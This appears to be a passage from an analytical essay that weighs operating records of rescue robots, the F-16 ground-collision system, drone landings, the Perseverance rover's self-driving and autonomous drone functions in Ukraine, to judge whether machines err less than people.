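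Adding sensors also doesn't solve the recognition problem. A radar image is a pattern of echoes that looks little like a photograph and changes sharply with the angle, so software needs separate training examples for it. For most enemy equipment, these are even scarcer than photographs. Opponents can respond by cooling real vehicles or fitting decoys with heaters and metal reflectors. Multi-spectral camouflage is meant to work against several kinds of sensors, but Stein and colleagues tested it only in photographs, so the fairly mild loss they found does not show how well it hides a vehicle from thermal cameras or radar.

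Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If fog makes a camera miss 20% of vehicles and a radar independently misses 10%, a robot that accepts either detection would miss only 2%. But accepting either detection also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently gave a false alarm on 5% of harmless sightings, the robot would give one on nearly 10%. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut false alarms to 0.25% but increase misses to 28%.

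People can also read thermal and radar images, and often do. According to York, the Maven comparison used various types of imaging data, so the people who scored 84% to the machine's 60% were not limited to what the naked eye can see. A machine can watch every sensor at once without tiring, which helps when a robot produces more images than anyone can look at. But that does not mean it recognises what the sensors show more accurately than a trained operator looking at the same screens, and in the published Maven figures it did not.

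## Operating records from rescue, flight and Mars

Controlled trials and image tests last minutes or days, under conditions their organisers choose. Operating records cover years of real work, including the snagged cables, bad weather and tired crews that trials tend to leave out. Their weakness is that machines and people do different jobs, so accident rates partly reflect how operators divide the work. Operators give machines the jobs they expect them to manage and leave the rest to people, except in places that would kill a person, where machines get the worst jobs.

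### Rescue robots and their operators

Operators steered all the disaster robots that Murphy showed in her talk, so the robots' record is weak evidence about autonomous judgement. It is better evidence about how often machines break in rubble and how much overloaded operators contribute to failures.

Jennifer Carlson and Murphy pooled ten studies of ground robots in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005). The studies covered 15 models used in search and rescue or by the military, and one examined the response at the World Trade Center in 2001. The mean time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a robot with a 6-hour mean has a 51% chance of finishing a four-hour search without a failure, and one with a 20-hour mean has an 82% chance. Current machines are probably sturdier. There is no matching figure for people because the studies counted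 breakdowns, and the equivalents for a rescuer would be injuries and exhaustion.

Murphy has also attributed about half of the failures in disaster deployments to human error. Autonomous software would not necessarily have halved the failures, because software adds mistakes of its own and the robot's design contributes to some of the operators' mistakes.

According to Murphy, an operator has to cope with what the screen shows, the task and the rest of the team, and errors become likely when these demands together exceed the operator's capacity. She calls a mission an emergency when lack of sleep, rusty skills or worry has reduced that capacity, and she considers trying something new during an emergency the worst case.

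Her examples show that familiar equipment doesn't protect a crew from this. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the operators knew the drones, the missions and the workplaces, but they were tired, slightly out of practice and under pressure over costs. At the Kilauea eruption in 2018, extremely tired crews flew a familiar mission at night from an unsafe position.

Murphy explains why autonomy has helped exhausted people much less than it should. Engineers mostly automate the actions themselves and give less thought to generating options, choosing between them and monitoring the result. Even if a drone holds its position perfectly, a tired person still has to decide where to look and notice when something has gone wrong. If the autonomy is also unpredictable, the operator has to watch the software as well as the disaster, which is a good reason to switch the autonomy off.

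A physically hostile environment can strand a robot, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Operators steered American PackBot robots into the reactor buildings in April 2011. A Japanese robot, Quince, followed in June, trailing a communication cable because radio does not carry well through thick concrete. It lost its cable connection that October and remained in the Unit 2 reactor building.

Robots sent further in, to the containment vessels around the reactors, did not last long. One got stuck in Unit 1 in 2015 after travelling about ten metres. In February 2017 operators withdrew a cleaning robot from Unit 2 after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera picture, and the next robot jammed a track on the debris before it reached its goal. That July a swimming robot filmed what looked like melted fuel in Unit 3.

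No person could have done this work, because the radiation inside would have killed them within minutes. A robot that sends pictures for two hours and then fails has therefore done better than any possible alternative, even though the record is terrible when judged by how many machines came back. None of these losses came from a bad autonomous decision. Autonomy might have saved Quince, which could have driven itself back after losing the cable. Autonomy would have been less useful for recognising melted fuel, because nobody had pictures of it to train the software on.

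Later work at the plant relied more on purpose-built tools and long preparation than on autonomy. In November 2024, a remotely operated telescopic device brought out the first sample of melted fuel, weighing less than a gram. The first attempt, in August, had stopped before the device went in because workers had put its push-pipes in the wrong order, and the cameras failed in September. As the pipe error shows, people elsewhere can still make mistakes when a machine replaces the person in the dangerous room.

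Straube, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) report in *The Challenge of Autonomy* that missions in hostile environments still typically use remote control. The cave search trial suggests that robots could now do more of the exploring on their own, under a supervisor. Disaster agencies would still need failure rates from real deployments before relying on this autonomy.

### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

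Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, become absorbed in a target or lost track of which way is up. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The share of deaths is higher because pilots don't eject if they don't realise they are about to crash.

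Engineers first fitted six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour "hadn't changed", an engineer named Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to warnings, and conscious pilots received so many premature ones that they ignored the systems or switched them off. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that the older software gave false pull-up warnings and usually gave real ones late.

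The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control instead. It carries a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover at that moment. It intervenes only when that path is about to come too close to the ground. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands control back to the pilot.

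The system acts only at the last moment to avoid interfering with a capable pilot, on the assumption that any pilot able to recover would already have started. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so an earlier trigger would disrupt attacks and training. Its designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Pilots can also override the system to stay in control, as Defence Blog notes.

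Air Combat Command reports that the test programme, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and in May of that year it made its fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These successes are unusually convincing because the recorder shows a jet heading for the ground and a pilot taking no action to avoid it.

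AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths (0.98 × 75% = 73.5%). AFRL's count of saves isn't enough to confirm the 98% figure, because it comes without a count of the equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. Eleven saves and no such losses would fit the claim well, but if there were five losses, the system would have prevented only 69% of the crashes it faced.

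It gives no count of false activations either, and those decide whether pilots leave the system on. Suppose 600 jets each fly 200 hours a year and the system makes one or two saves a year across the fleet. That is one save for every 60,000 to 120,000 flight hours. If the system took over needlessly once in 1,000 hours, it would do so 60 to 120 times for each pilot it saved. This is a more extreme form of the sentry post's problem with rare threats. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes small changes since 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries and height margins, intended to widen protection and reduce these nuisance activations. Doing both requires more accurate predictions, not just a different threshold.

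The comparison here is between a pilot with automatic recovery and the same pilot with only a warning. Automatic recovery clearly helps, and the six earlier systems suggest that the authority to act had been the missing element. But the software takes over only when the pilot seems to have failed, so all of its saves are human errors by definition, and the count leaves out the many dives from which pilots recovered unaided. The 11 saves therefore show that a pilot is safer with this software than without it, which is the more useful finding for the Air Force, but not that the software flies a fighter better than a pilot does.

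### Landing large drones

Landing also seems to suit machines. For years, remote pilots landed the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones by hand, using video from the nose camera and unable to feel the aircraft sink. The Army's Gray Eagle, a later relative of the Predator from the same manufacturer, lands itself. So does the Air Force's Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone that its crew direct with a keyboard and mouse.

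Automatic landing does not appear to have been the main factor in accident rates, because the Global Hawk, which lands automatically, had a worse record than the Predator and Reaper, which pilots landed by hand. In 2012 Bloomberg compiled Air Force data showing 15.16 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the Global Hawk and 9.31 for all three types combined, so the rate for the Predator and Reaper together must have been below 9.31.

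Automatic landing probably didn't cause the Global Hawk's high accident rate. The fleet was small and fairly new, so a few accidents were enough to produce a high rate, and an accident at 18,000 metres has nothing to do with landing. An aircraft's overall accident rate therefore doesn't measure how well its software lands it.

The Predator seems a fairer comparison for the Gray Eagle because their airframes are related, but the Gray Eagle is newer and has more backup electronics. A local Air Force team would launch a Predator, hand it over by satellite to a crew in the United States, and take it back for the landing, while the Army's Gray Eagle crews generally worked from the region where the drone was flying. A lower accident rate for the Gray Eagle could come from the aircraft, fewer handovers, or the landing software.

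Long flights also hide differences in landing skill. Suppose flights average 20 hours, so that 100,000 hours include 5,000 landings. If remote pilots crash once in 2,500 landings and software once in 10,000, landing accidents fall from 2 to 0.5. With six accidents from other causes in both fleets, the totals are 8 and 6.5. Software that is four times as safe at landing would lower the overall rate by only 19%, and a better engine could easily do as much. (All these numbers are invented.)

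The Reaper has since gained automatic take-off and landing, so a better test would compare its landing accidents per landing before and after the change. That test would also need records of whether the pilot or the software landed the aircraft in strong crosswinds. If crews took over whenever the wind exceeded the software's limits, pilots would be left with the more difficult landings. Software plausibly lands large drones better than pilots do, since a runway is flat, surveyed and in a known place, but the accident totals alone don't establish this.

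### Ninety per cent autonomous on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, has the longest record of any robot driving itself on another world. By 11 October 2026 it had travelled 45.22 km, passing the 45.16 km that the Opportunity rover covered in almost 15 years, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026).

The signal delay between Earth and Mars prevents anyone from steering the Perseverance rover in real time, so engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day's activities and send it a route. On long drives, the route consists of waypoints and "keep-out zones" that the rover must not enter. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* explains that the navigation software, AutoNav, checks up to 15 metres ahead for hazards, picks a clear path and steers along it.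 According to NASA JPL, the older Curiosity rover's software treats the vehicle as a disc, so it rejects gaps that the rover could pass through at the right heading. Perseverance's software takes heading into account.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the distance the rover drove up to December 2025 by driving mode.

| What the rover does | Share of distance | Metres per hour | Longest in one day |
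|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way around hazards | 75.3% | 92.7 | 403 m |
| Follows a set path but stops at hazards | 0.6% | 91.3 | 39 m |
| Follows the path from Earth regardless of its own map | 23.4% | 82.5 | 93 m |

They also state that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, the figure most news reports use. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, show that this larger figure includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but ignored the map and followed the path humans had set. Those drives made up 15.3% of the distance by September 2024, and adding them to the first two kinds gives 91%. The 75% figure is better for comparing judgement, because it counts only drives on which the rover chose its own path. That is still far above Curiosity's figure, which IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous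 Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts at about 6.2%. Software doesn't account for the whole gap, since Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, mention that wheel damage and scientific priorities also limited Curiosity's autonomous driving.

AutoNav's apparent speed advantage in the table is doubtful. In the 2024 figures from Verma and colleagues, driving on a human-planned path averaged 82.7 metres an hour overall, even though each of its component modes averaged about 99 or more. The overall figure includes some 15 hours that belong to none of the components. Without those hours, human-planned driving averages almost 100 metres an hour, against 92 for AutoNav. But autonomy no longer slows driving much. Earlier rovers drove four to ten times more slowly with it switched on, because they had to stop and compute.

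AutoNav's main advantage is that it lets the rover drive farther each day. Planners on Earth see the ground from where the rover last parked, and in the 2022 campaign they typically planned no more than the first 30 metres in detail. Beyond that, the rover's cameras provide a much better view than the planners have. In June 2025 the rover drove 411.7 metres in one Martian day, 403 of them autonomously. But AutoNav has outperformed only planners on Earth, and a person riding in the rover might well do better still. In 1972 the Apollo 17 astronauts drove about 36 km across the Moon in under five hours of driving, although they had a faster vehicle and could see the ground ahead.

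### The long way round

In the 2022 campaign, the best-documented part of this record, Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 31 Martian days, 94.8% of it with AutoNav. The team planned 27 drives and the rover carried out 24. The team lost one drive when an Earth-based planning tool broke down, and two more to a software bug that restarted the rover mid-drive.

Only one drive ended because AutoNav could find no safe path. The rover was on the third day of a weekend plan and had driven about 470 metres without anyone correcting its position estimate. The uncertainty in that estimate had grown so large that AutoNav could no longer guarantee a path between two craters that avoided the keep-out zones around them. The planners had expected this. They looked at new images, reset the position estimate and sent the rover between the craters.

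One such stop in 24 drives is impressive, but people had picked the route to suit the software. The start and finish were 2.4 km apart in a straight line across Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. Rankin and colleagues report that the planners chose a 4.8 km detour because they expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 metres a day on the easier ground, and less than 50 on many days in Séítah. The decision was sensible, but it means the campaign's failure rate applies to ground that experts had chosen because the software could handle it.

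AutoNav can manage rougher ground than that. In 2023 it took the rover through a boulder field in six days of autonomous driving. According to NASA, the team estimated that Curiosity would have needed 12 more days. But from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover met slopes and rocks where AutoNav could find no acceptable path, and people guided it by hand. One obstacle was a 16-degree slope limit. Engineers had based it on tests of a Curiosity replica in pure sand dunes, so it was needlessly strict on firmer ground. They later relaxed the limits, and the rover climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously.

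So the people got some of the worst terrain, and their share of the record would look bad even if they drove better. Suppose a machine has 2 stoppages per 100 km on easy ground and 20 on hard ground, while people have 1 and 10. If the machine drives 90 km of easy ground and 10 km of hard, and people drive 10 km of easy ground and 90 km of hard, the machine will have 3.8 stoppages and the people 9.1. Judged by those totals alone, the machine would seem more than twice as reliable, although people have half its stoppage rate on both kinds of ground.

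Even stoppages are hard to count as errors. Verma and colleagues use "fault" for any interruption of a driving command, and nearly every AutoNav drive is meant to end in a fault because the rover keeps going until its time runs out. Stopping when it finds no safe path is usually a success too, since the alternative was to drive over something dangerous.

### Soft sand and featureless ground

The failures that do matter tend to involve something that a map of the ground's shape can't show. AutoNav uses only the geometry of the ground, so people have to mark possible sand traps for it. *Learning to Drive on Mars*, a study from September 2026, gives the same reason for adding a learned estimate of how easily a rover can cross each patch: wheels may slip on ground that a purely geometric planner would classify as passable.

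People misjudge sand as well. In autumn 2024 the planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the sand was very loose, and drive after drive ended in a fault. The planners then noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, guessed that it would be less slippery, and got the rover up by driving it across the slope and backwards. At another site, Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94% and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to reach. At Summerland Trail the planners misread the ground and then found a clever way up, but we can't tell from the record whether software would have done better at either task.

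Another weakness, which people don't share, is that robots navigating by camera can fail to measure their own movement on featureless ground. The Perseverance rover measures its movement by tracking features in successive images, a method called visual odometry, which has worked 99.83% of the time. But Maimone and colleagues report that 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total, happened on a single 75-metre stretch of exceptionally bland ground, less than 0.2% of the distance driven. Featureless ground also played a part in the crash of Ingenuity, the helicopter that travelled with the rover.

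This record also shows that assuming a constant failure rate can be badly wrong. The rover faulted on two of its first three drives on a 75-metre stretch, even though its 99.83% success rate made it seem almost certain to get through. It got across because people decided to switch off the usual fault protection and require a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it. The software had the same images but was not permitted to relax its own rules.

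Machines are starting to do some of the planners' work. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover drove routes whose waypoints came from generative AI instead of human planners. Two drives are far too few to calculate an error rate. In February 2026 the rover also located itself twice by matching its own images to a map made from orbit. This could remove the growing uncertainty about its position that stopped it between the craters in 2022, which would give it one less reason to wait for people. The first attempt failed because of a memory error. The chip that does the matching has no protection against radiation, and the rover now repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two runs agree.

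### When the machine has the advantage

The ground-avoidance system and the rover have the strongest records here, and their tasks share important features. Hills and boulders don't react to the machine. As in the drone races, the goal is exact, and sensors or maps supply most of the information the machine needs. People are also badly placed to act, because the pilot may be unconscious or distracted and the rover's operators are on Earth.

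Having a safe fallback helps these systems as much as any of the factors above. When AutoNav can't identify a safe path, the rover stops and usually loses a day. When Auto GCAS detects no danger, the pilot, who is normally very good at flying, stays in control. But a robot that stops inside a damaged reactor may be lost and may block the next one, and a vehicle that stops under fire is an easy target. The same software, programmed to stop under uncertainty, could therefore have an excellent record on Mars and a poor one in battle.

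Machines often get the easier cases, as they did on the detour around Séítah, but sometimes they get the harder ones. Fukushima's robots had the worst job on the site, and Auto GCAS takes over only when a pilot has failed to pull out of a dive. To correct for these differences in difficulty, operators would have to grade each job before deciding who does it, and log every takeover with its reason.

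The rover team could attempt a direct comparison between human planners and AutoNav with fairly little effort. Perseverance already sends home a sample of the images that AutoNav used, roughly one pair for every five metres of driving. Planners could mark the path they would have taken on those images before seeing what AutoNav chose. This would show how often planners and AutoNav choose different paths over the same ground, although nobody could drive the rejected paths to see how they would have turned out.

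## Autonomous functions in the war in Ukraine

Unlike the ground on Mars, the armies in Ukraine react to each other's machines by jamming radios, setting out decoys and hiding their equipment, so the environment is hostile in both senses. Drones reportedly hit their targets 10% to 20% of the time when people steer them all the way, and 70% to 80% when software takes over for the last stretch. Whether this means that the software makes fewer errors than people depends on which part of the attack it carries out.

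| Function | What the software does | Who chooses the target | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out the drone's position from camera images | A person | Arriving at the wrong place |
| Terminal guidance | Keeps one object in view and steers into it | A person | Hitting the ground or a neighbouring object |
| Target recognition | Marks and labels objects in the picture | A person, helped by the labels | Missing a tank, or labelling a tractor as one |
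| Choice of target | Decides which object to attack | The software | Attacking the wrong object |

Drones need the first function because both sides jam GPS. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes Ukrainian long-range drones that follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and cross a 60 km-wide strip of jamming along the border. An onboard computer finds the drone's position by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain images. The method needs visible detail on the ground, as Perseverance's does. Camera-based navigation on drones from the American company Skydio at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground offered too few features from higher up. Skydio later extended the limit to 300 metres.

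Even a drone that recognised trucks perfectly would attack the wrong ones if a navigation error took it to the wrong road. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), a Ukrainian expert warns that a drone flying 200 km by itself may develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

### How terminal guidance holds a target

Most of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9, a widely used guidance module. The pilot flies the drone manually to the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the radio link. If the link is failing, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. After seeing and confirming a target, the pilot locks the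 software on to that point in the picture. The software then flies the drone into the target without further commands, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

Inside such a module, one program follows the object from frame to frame and another controls the flight. If the object drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left until the object is back in the right place. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, a neural network also updates the object's outline as it moves. All of this software runs on the drone, so cutting the radio link does not stop the attack.

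Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Terminal guidance works against them because the software can lock on from a kilometre away and cross the jammed zone without the pilot, whereas a pilot steering by radio loses control just when precision matters most. Terminal guidance also removes the effect of signal delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h, the top speed VGI-9 can handle, moves 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at its position on the screen will miss.

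In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link to the operator and still struck what was probably a Russian tank, which the operator had chosen as the target before the link failed. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, described the strike in a September 2026 article in Salon. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off such a drone if a civilian car stops beside the target.

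### Where the hit rates come from

Bondar based the CSIS study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Their agreement makes the figures more credible, but they may have heard the same estimate from one another, and manufacturers have an interest in a high number. The study does not include the counts of launches and hits behind these ranges.

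CSIS also reports that an attack now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This fits the hit rates, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate (1 ÷ 0.12) and 1.3 at 75%. It may be the same estimate in another form, though, so it adds little independent support.

The software's advantage is also smaller over skilled pilots. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30% to 50%. The software would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to hit as those pilots, rather than three to four times. Ordinary pilots gain the most from the software, and they can learn to use its automatic functions in a day or less.

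Much of that advantage may come from not needing a radio link. If jamming and hills cut the link before impact on 60% of flights and a pilot hit the target on 35% of the rest (both figures are invented), the pilot's overall hit rate would be 14%. Software that steered no better than the pilot but needed no link would hit 35% of the time, and only the further rise to 75% would come from better steering. This distinction hardly matters to an army choosing equipment, but it matters when comparing errors, because a pilot who loses the picture has not misjudged anything.

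Success is also defined fairly loosely. A strike counts if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where a hit would destroy it.

A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) gives AI-assisted interceptor drones success rates "as high as 95%". This figure does not show whether the CSIS estimate still holds, because attacking other aircraft is a different task and "as high as" describes the best results rather than the usual ones.

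The original estimate came from a small group of drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If the first ones went to better units or easier targets, their hit rate would overstate what the software could do elsewhere. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If half of an equally large fleet hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average would be 45%. That is three times the old rate, which doesn't support the article's prediction of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". Reports that McAuliffe reviewed in September 2026 suggest that drones with autonomous functions were still only a small percentage of the millions that both sides had deployed.

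### Hitting the chosen target and choosing the right one

In all these figures, a person chose the target before the software began to steer. A drone that accurately hits a decoy, an already destroyed vehicle or a civilian van has made no steering error, and a count of hits may include the strike as a success.

Suppose pilots choose the wrong object on 10 of every 100 launches. If autonomous steering raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, correct strikes per 100 launches would rise from 13.5 to 67.5, and wrong ones from 1.5 to 7.5. One strike in ten would still be on the wrong object. An army that needs a fixed number of hits would therefore strike no more wrong objects than before, but an army that launches as many drones as it can build would strike five times as many.

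Terminal guidance might also affect how well pilots choose targets. A pilot who doesn't have to fly the last stretch can give more attention to the image. But a pilot who locks on from farther away has less evidence to judge by, because an object a kilometre away looks less than a third as wide as it does at 300 metres. The scene also has more time to change after the decision, since a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre and 11 seconds to cover 300 metres.

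CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise objects has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. The longer range is useful, particularly against jammers, but it does not measure how often the software labels objects correctly. ZIR, a Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, has labels for infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, though the list of labels does not show how often the software confuses a minivan with a military vehicle.

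The study is inconsistent about decoys. Its summary says that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but a later chapter lists inflatable tanks and camouflage among the main obstacles and says that they confuse both algorithms and operators. The later account fits better with the recognition tests, in which unfamiliar conditions lowered accuracy. Developers clearly know about the problem, since a team in Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate test set that includes tanks in other colours, under anti-drone nets and hidden in bushes. Miss and false alarm rates on those pictures would reveal more about errors than the recognition range does.

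### Drones that choose for themselves

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the leading example of a system that can choose its own target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the American firm Nvidia. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence concluded the drone navigates by comparing live images with stored photographs of the terrain. McAuliffe adds that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications that would suggest an operator was controlling them.

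This is good evidence that the V2U can fly and attack without a pilot, but its parts can't show how often it picks the right target. The people who launch it also have few ways to find out, because a drone without a radio can't send back pictures.

Ukraine has tried similar systems. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters attacked whatever they found in an area. The drones had no video link. UNITED24 Media reports that people later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Such an inspection can miss victims, and it can't establish what each drone did or what it identified as its target. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which makes it doubtful that they chose targets at all.

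In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chose targets without a radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. According to Tom's Hardware, the targets were fuel storage and military equipment. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian units fly far behind the front, has guidance that lets it select its target independently.

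These accounts are hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules, which UNITED24 Media says prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that even operators who verify targets are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, automation bias would leave many of the software's recognition errors uncorrected.

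### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Seven weeks later Kramer reported in the New York Times that, according to Ukrainian officials, an experimental AI system had been guiding it. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact aim point, probably propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

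The immediate error seems to have been in flying, although news coverage presented these as deaths from autonomous targeting. These accounts do not suggest that the software mistook the three people for a target, and it may well have recognised the tanks correctly. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, which would have endangered bystanders whether software or a pilot was steering. The crash also does not show that a pilot would have done better, given how many ordinary FPV missions fail.

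The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong but incomplete. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, summarises the evidence reported in the New York Times article. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six that flew together transmitted radio signals. An unencrypted computer held terrain images and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of objects the drone should attack.

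The Polish report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, published by Rzeczpospolita, notes that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that software chose the target, because the drone could have followed a programmed route. The case therefore depends heavily on the code, which Ukrainian officials and experts described to the reporters. The reporters saw computers inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian system if the findings hold.

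It is also debatable whether the software chose a target. If the operators had chosen the petrol station, the software chose only where to hit it, which is less than the V2U reportedly does. If they gave the drone an area to search for something worth attacking, the software made the choice that defines an autonomous weapon under the US directive. McAuliffe takes roughly the first view and calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting.

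Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have already propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### Dating the claims that full autonomy is absent

In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield in Ukraine. That may already have been out of date, because by later accounts the V2U had entered combat in February. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that killer robots had not yet been deployed in Ukraine. She has since concluded in another report that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, a claim she discusses on The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

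*Defining Autonomy*, which CSIS published after the American memorandum of June 2026, still maintains that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although it says Russia has come closest with the V2U. To meet this standard, a machine would have to take a goal, plan its own route, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A drone that follows a human-planned route and then picks a truck to attack would not qualify, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, so these claims conflict less than they seem to.

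Other claims overstate autonomy. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that people often call a machine autonomous when it only carries out a preprogrammed routine. An October 2026 report by Andriy Kuzakov and Vasyl Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, has a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". In its summary, a speaker praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the person may not see it at all, and puts a square around it. That describes recognition and guidance, which is consistent with the CSIS range, but it does not show that the software decided what to attack.

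The experts who spoke to UNN expected drones to continue to need operators. One described an arrangement in which a person guides the drone to the area and the drone searches for the target by itself if the link fails. Jamming would then determine whether a person or the drone chooses the target, so any error count would have to include the same model of drone under both human and machine control.

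### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots reportedly carried out more than 22,000 missions in early 2026, helping an army that is very short of people. Commanders in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describe front-line units at 50% to 60% of their intended strength. In some sectors, they say, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front with machines and the small crews that control them.

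Those crews make it hard to use the missions as evidence about autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* describes ground robots, drones and uncrewed boats as dependent on a continuous link to a human operator. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns. According to CSIS, people were steering them all remotely, and Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to adapt autonomous navigation to ground vehicles. If the missions of early 2026 were mostly of this kind, they show how much dangerous work remotely controlled robots can take over from soldiers, but they don't show how well robots make decisions.

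A count of missions also can't show how many robots were lost. At a hypothetical loss rate of 10% per mission, 22,000 missions would lose 2,200 robots, and a robot would have a 35% chance of surviving ten trips. At a hypothetical 30%, they would lose 6,600, and the chance would be under 3%. Either rate might be acceptable for carrying ammunition along a road where soldiers would die. The causes of the losses would matter more for comparing robots' errors with people's, because a robot that drives into a visible ditch has made an error, while a well-driven robot destroyed by a shell has not. As at Fukushima, a high loss rate could also mean that the robots had the worst routes.

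### Errors that leave no record

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show how easily an autonomous system's error can go unrecorded. Antena 3's Romanian account, *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, notes that nobody had publicly linked the deaths to AI before the New York Times article. For seven weeks they were counted among the deaths from ordinary Russian air strikes, and other strikes may still be misclassified in the same way. Wreckage is also a biased sample. Investigators learn most from the attacks that did the least harm, because a drone that fails to explode leaves an intact computer, while one that explodes on its target destroys much of the evidence about its software.

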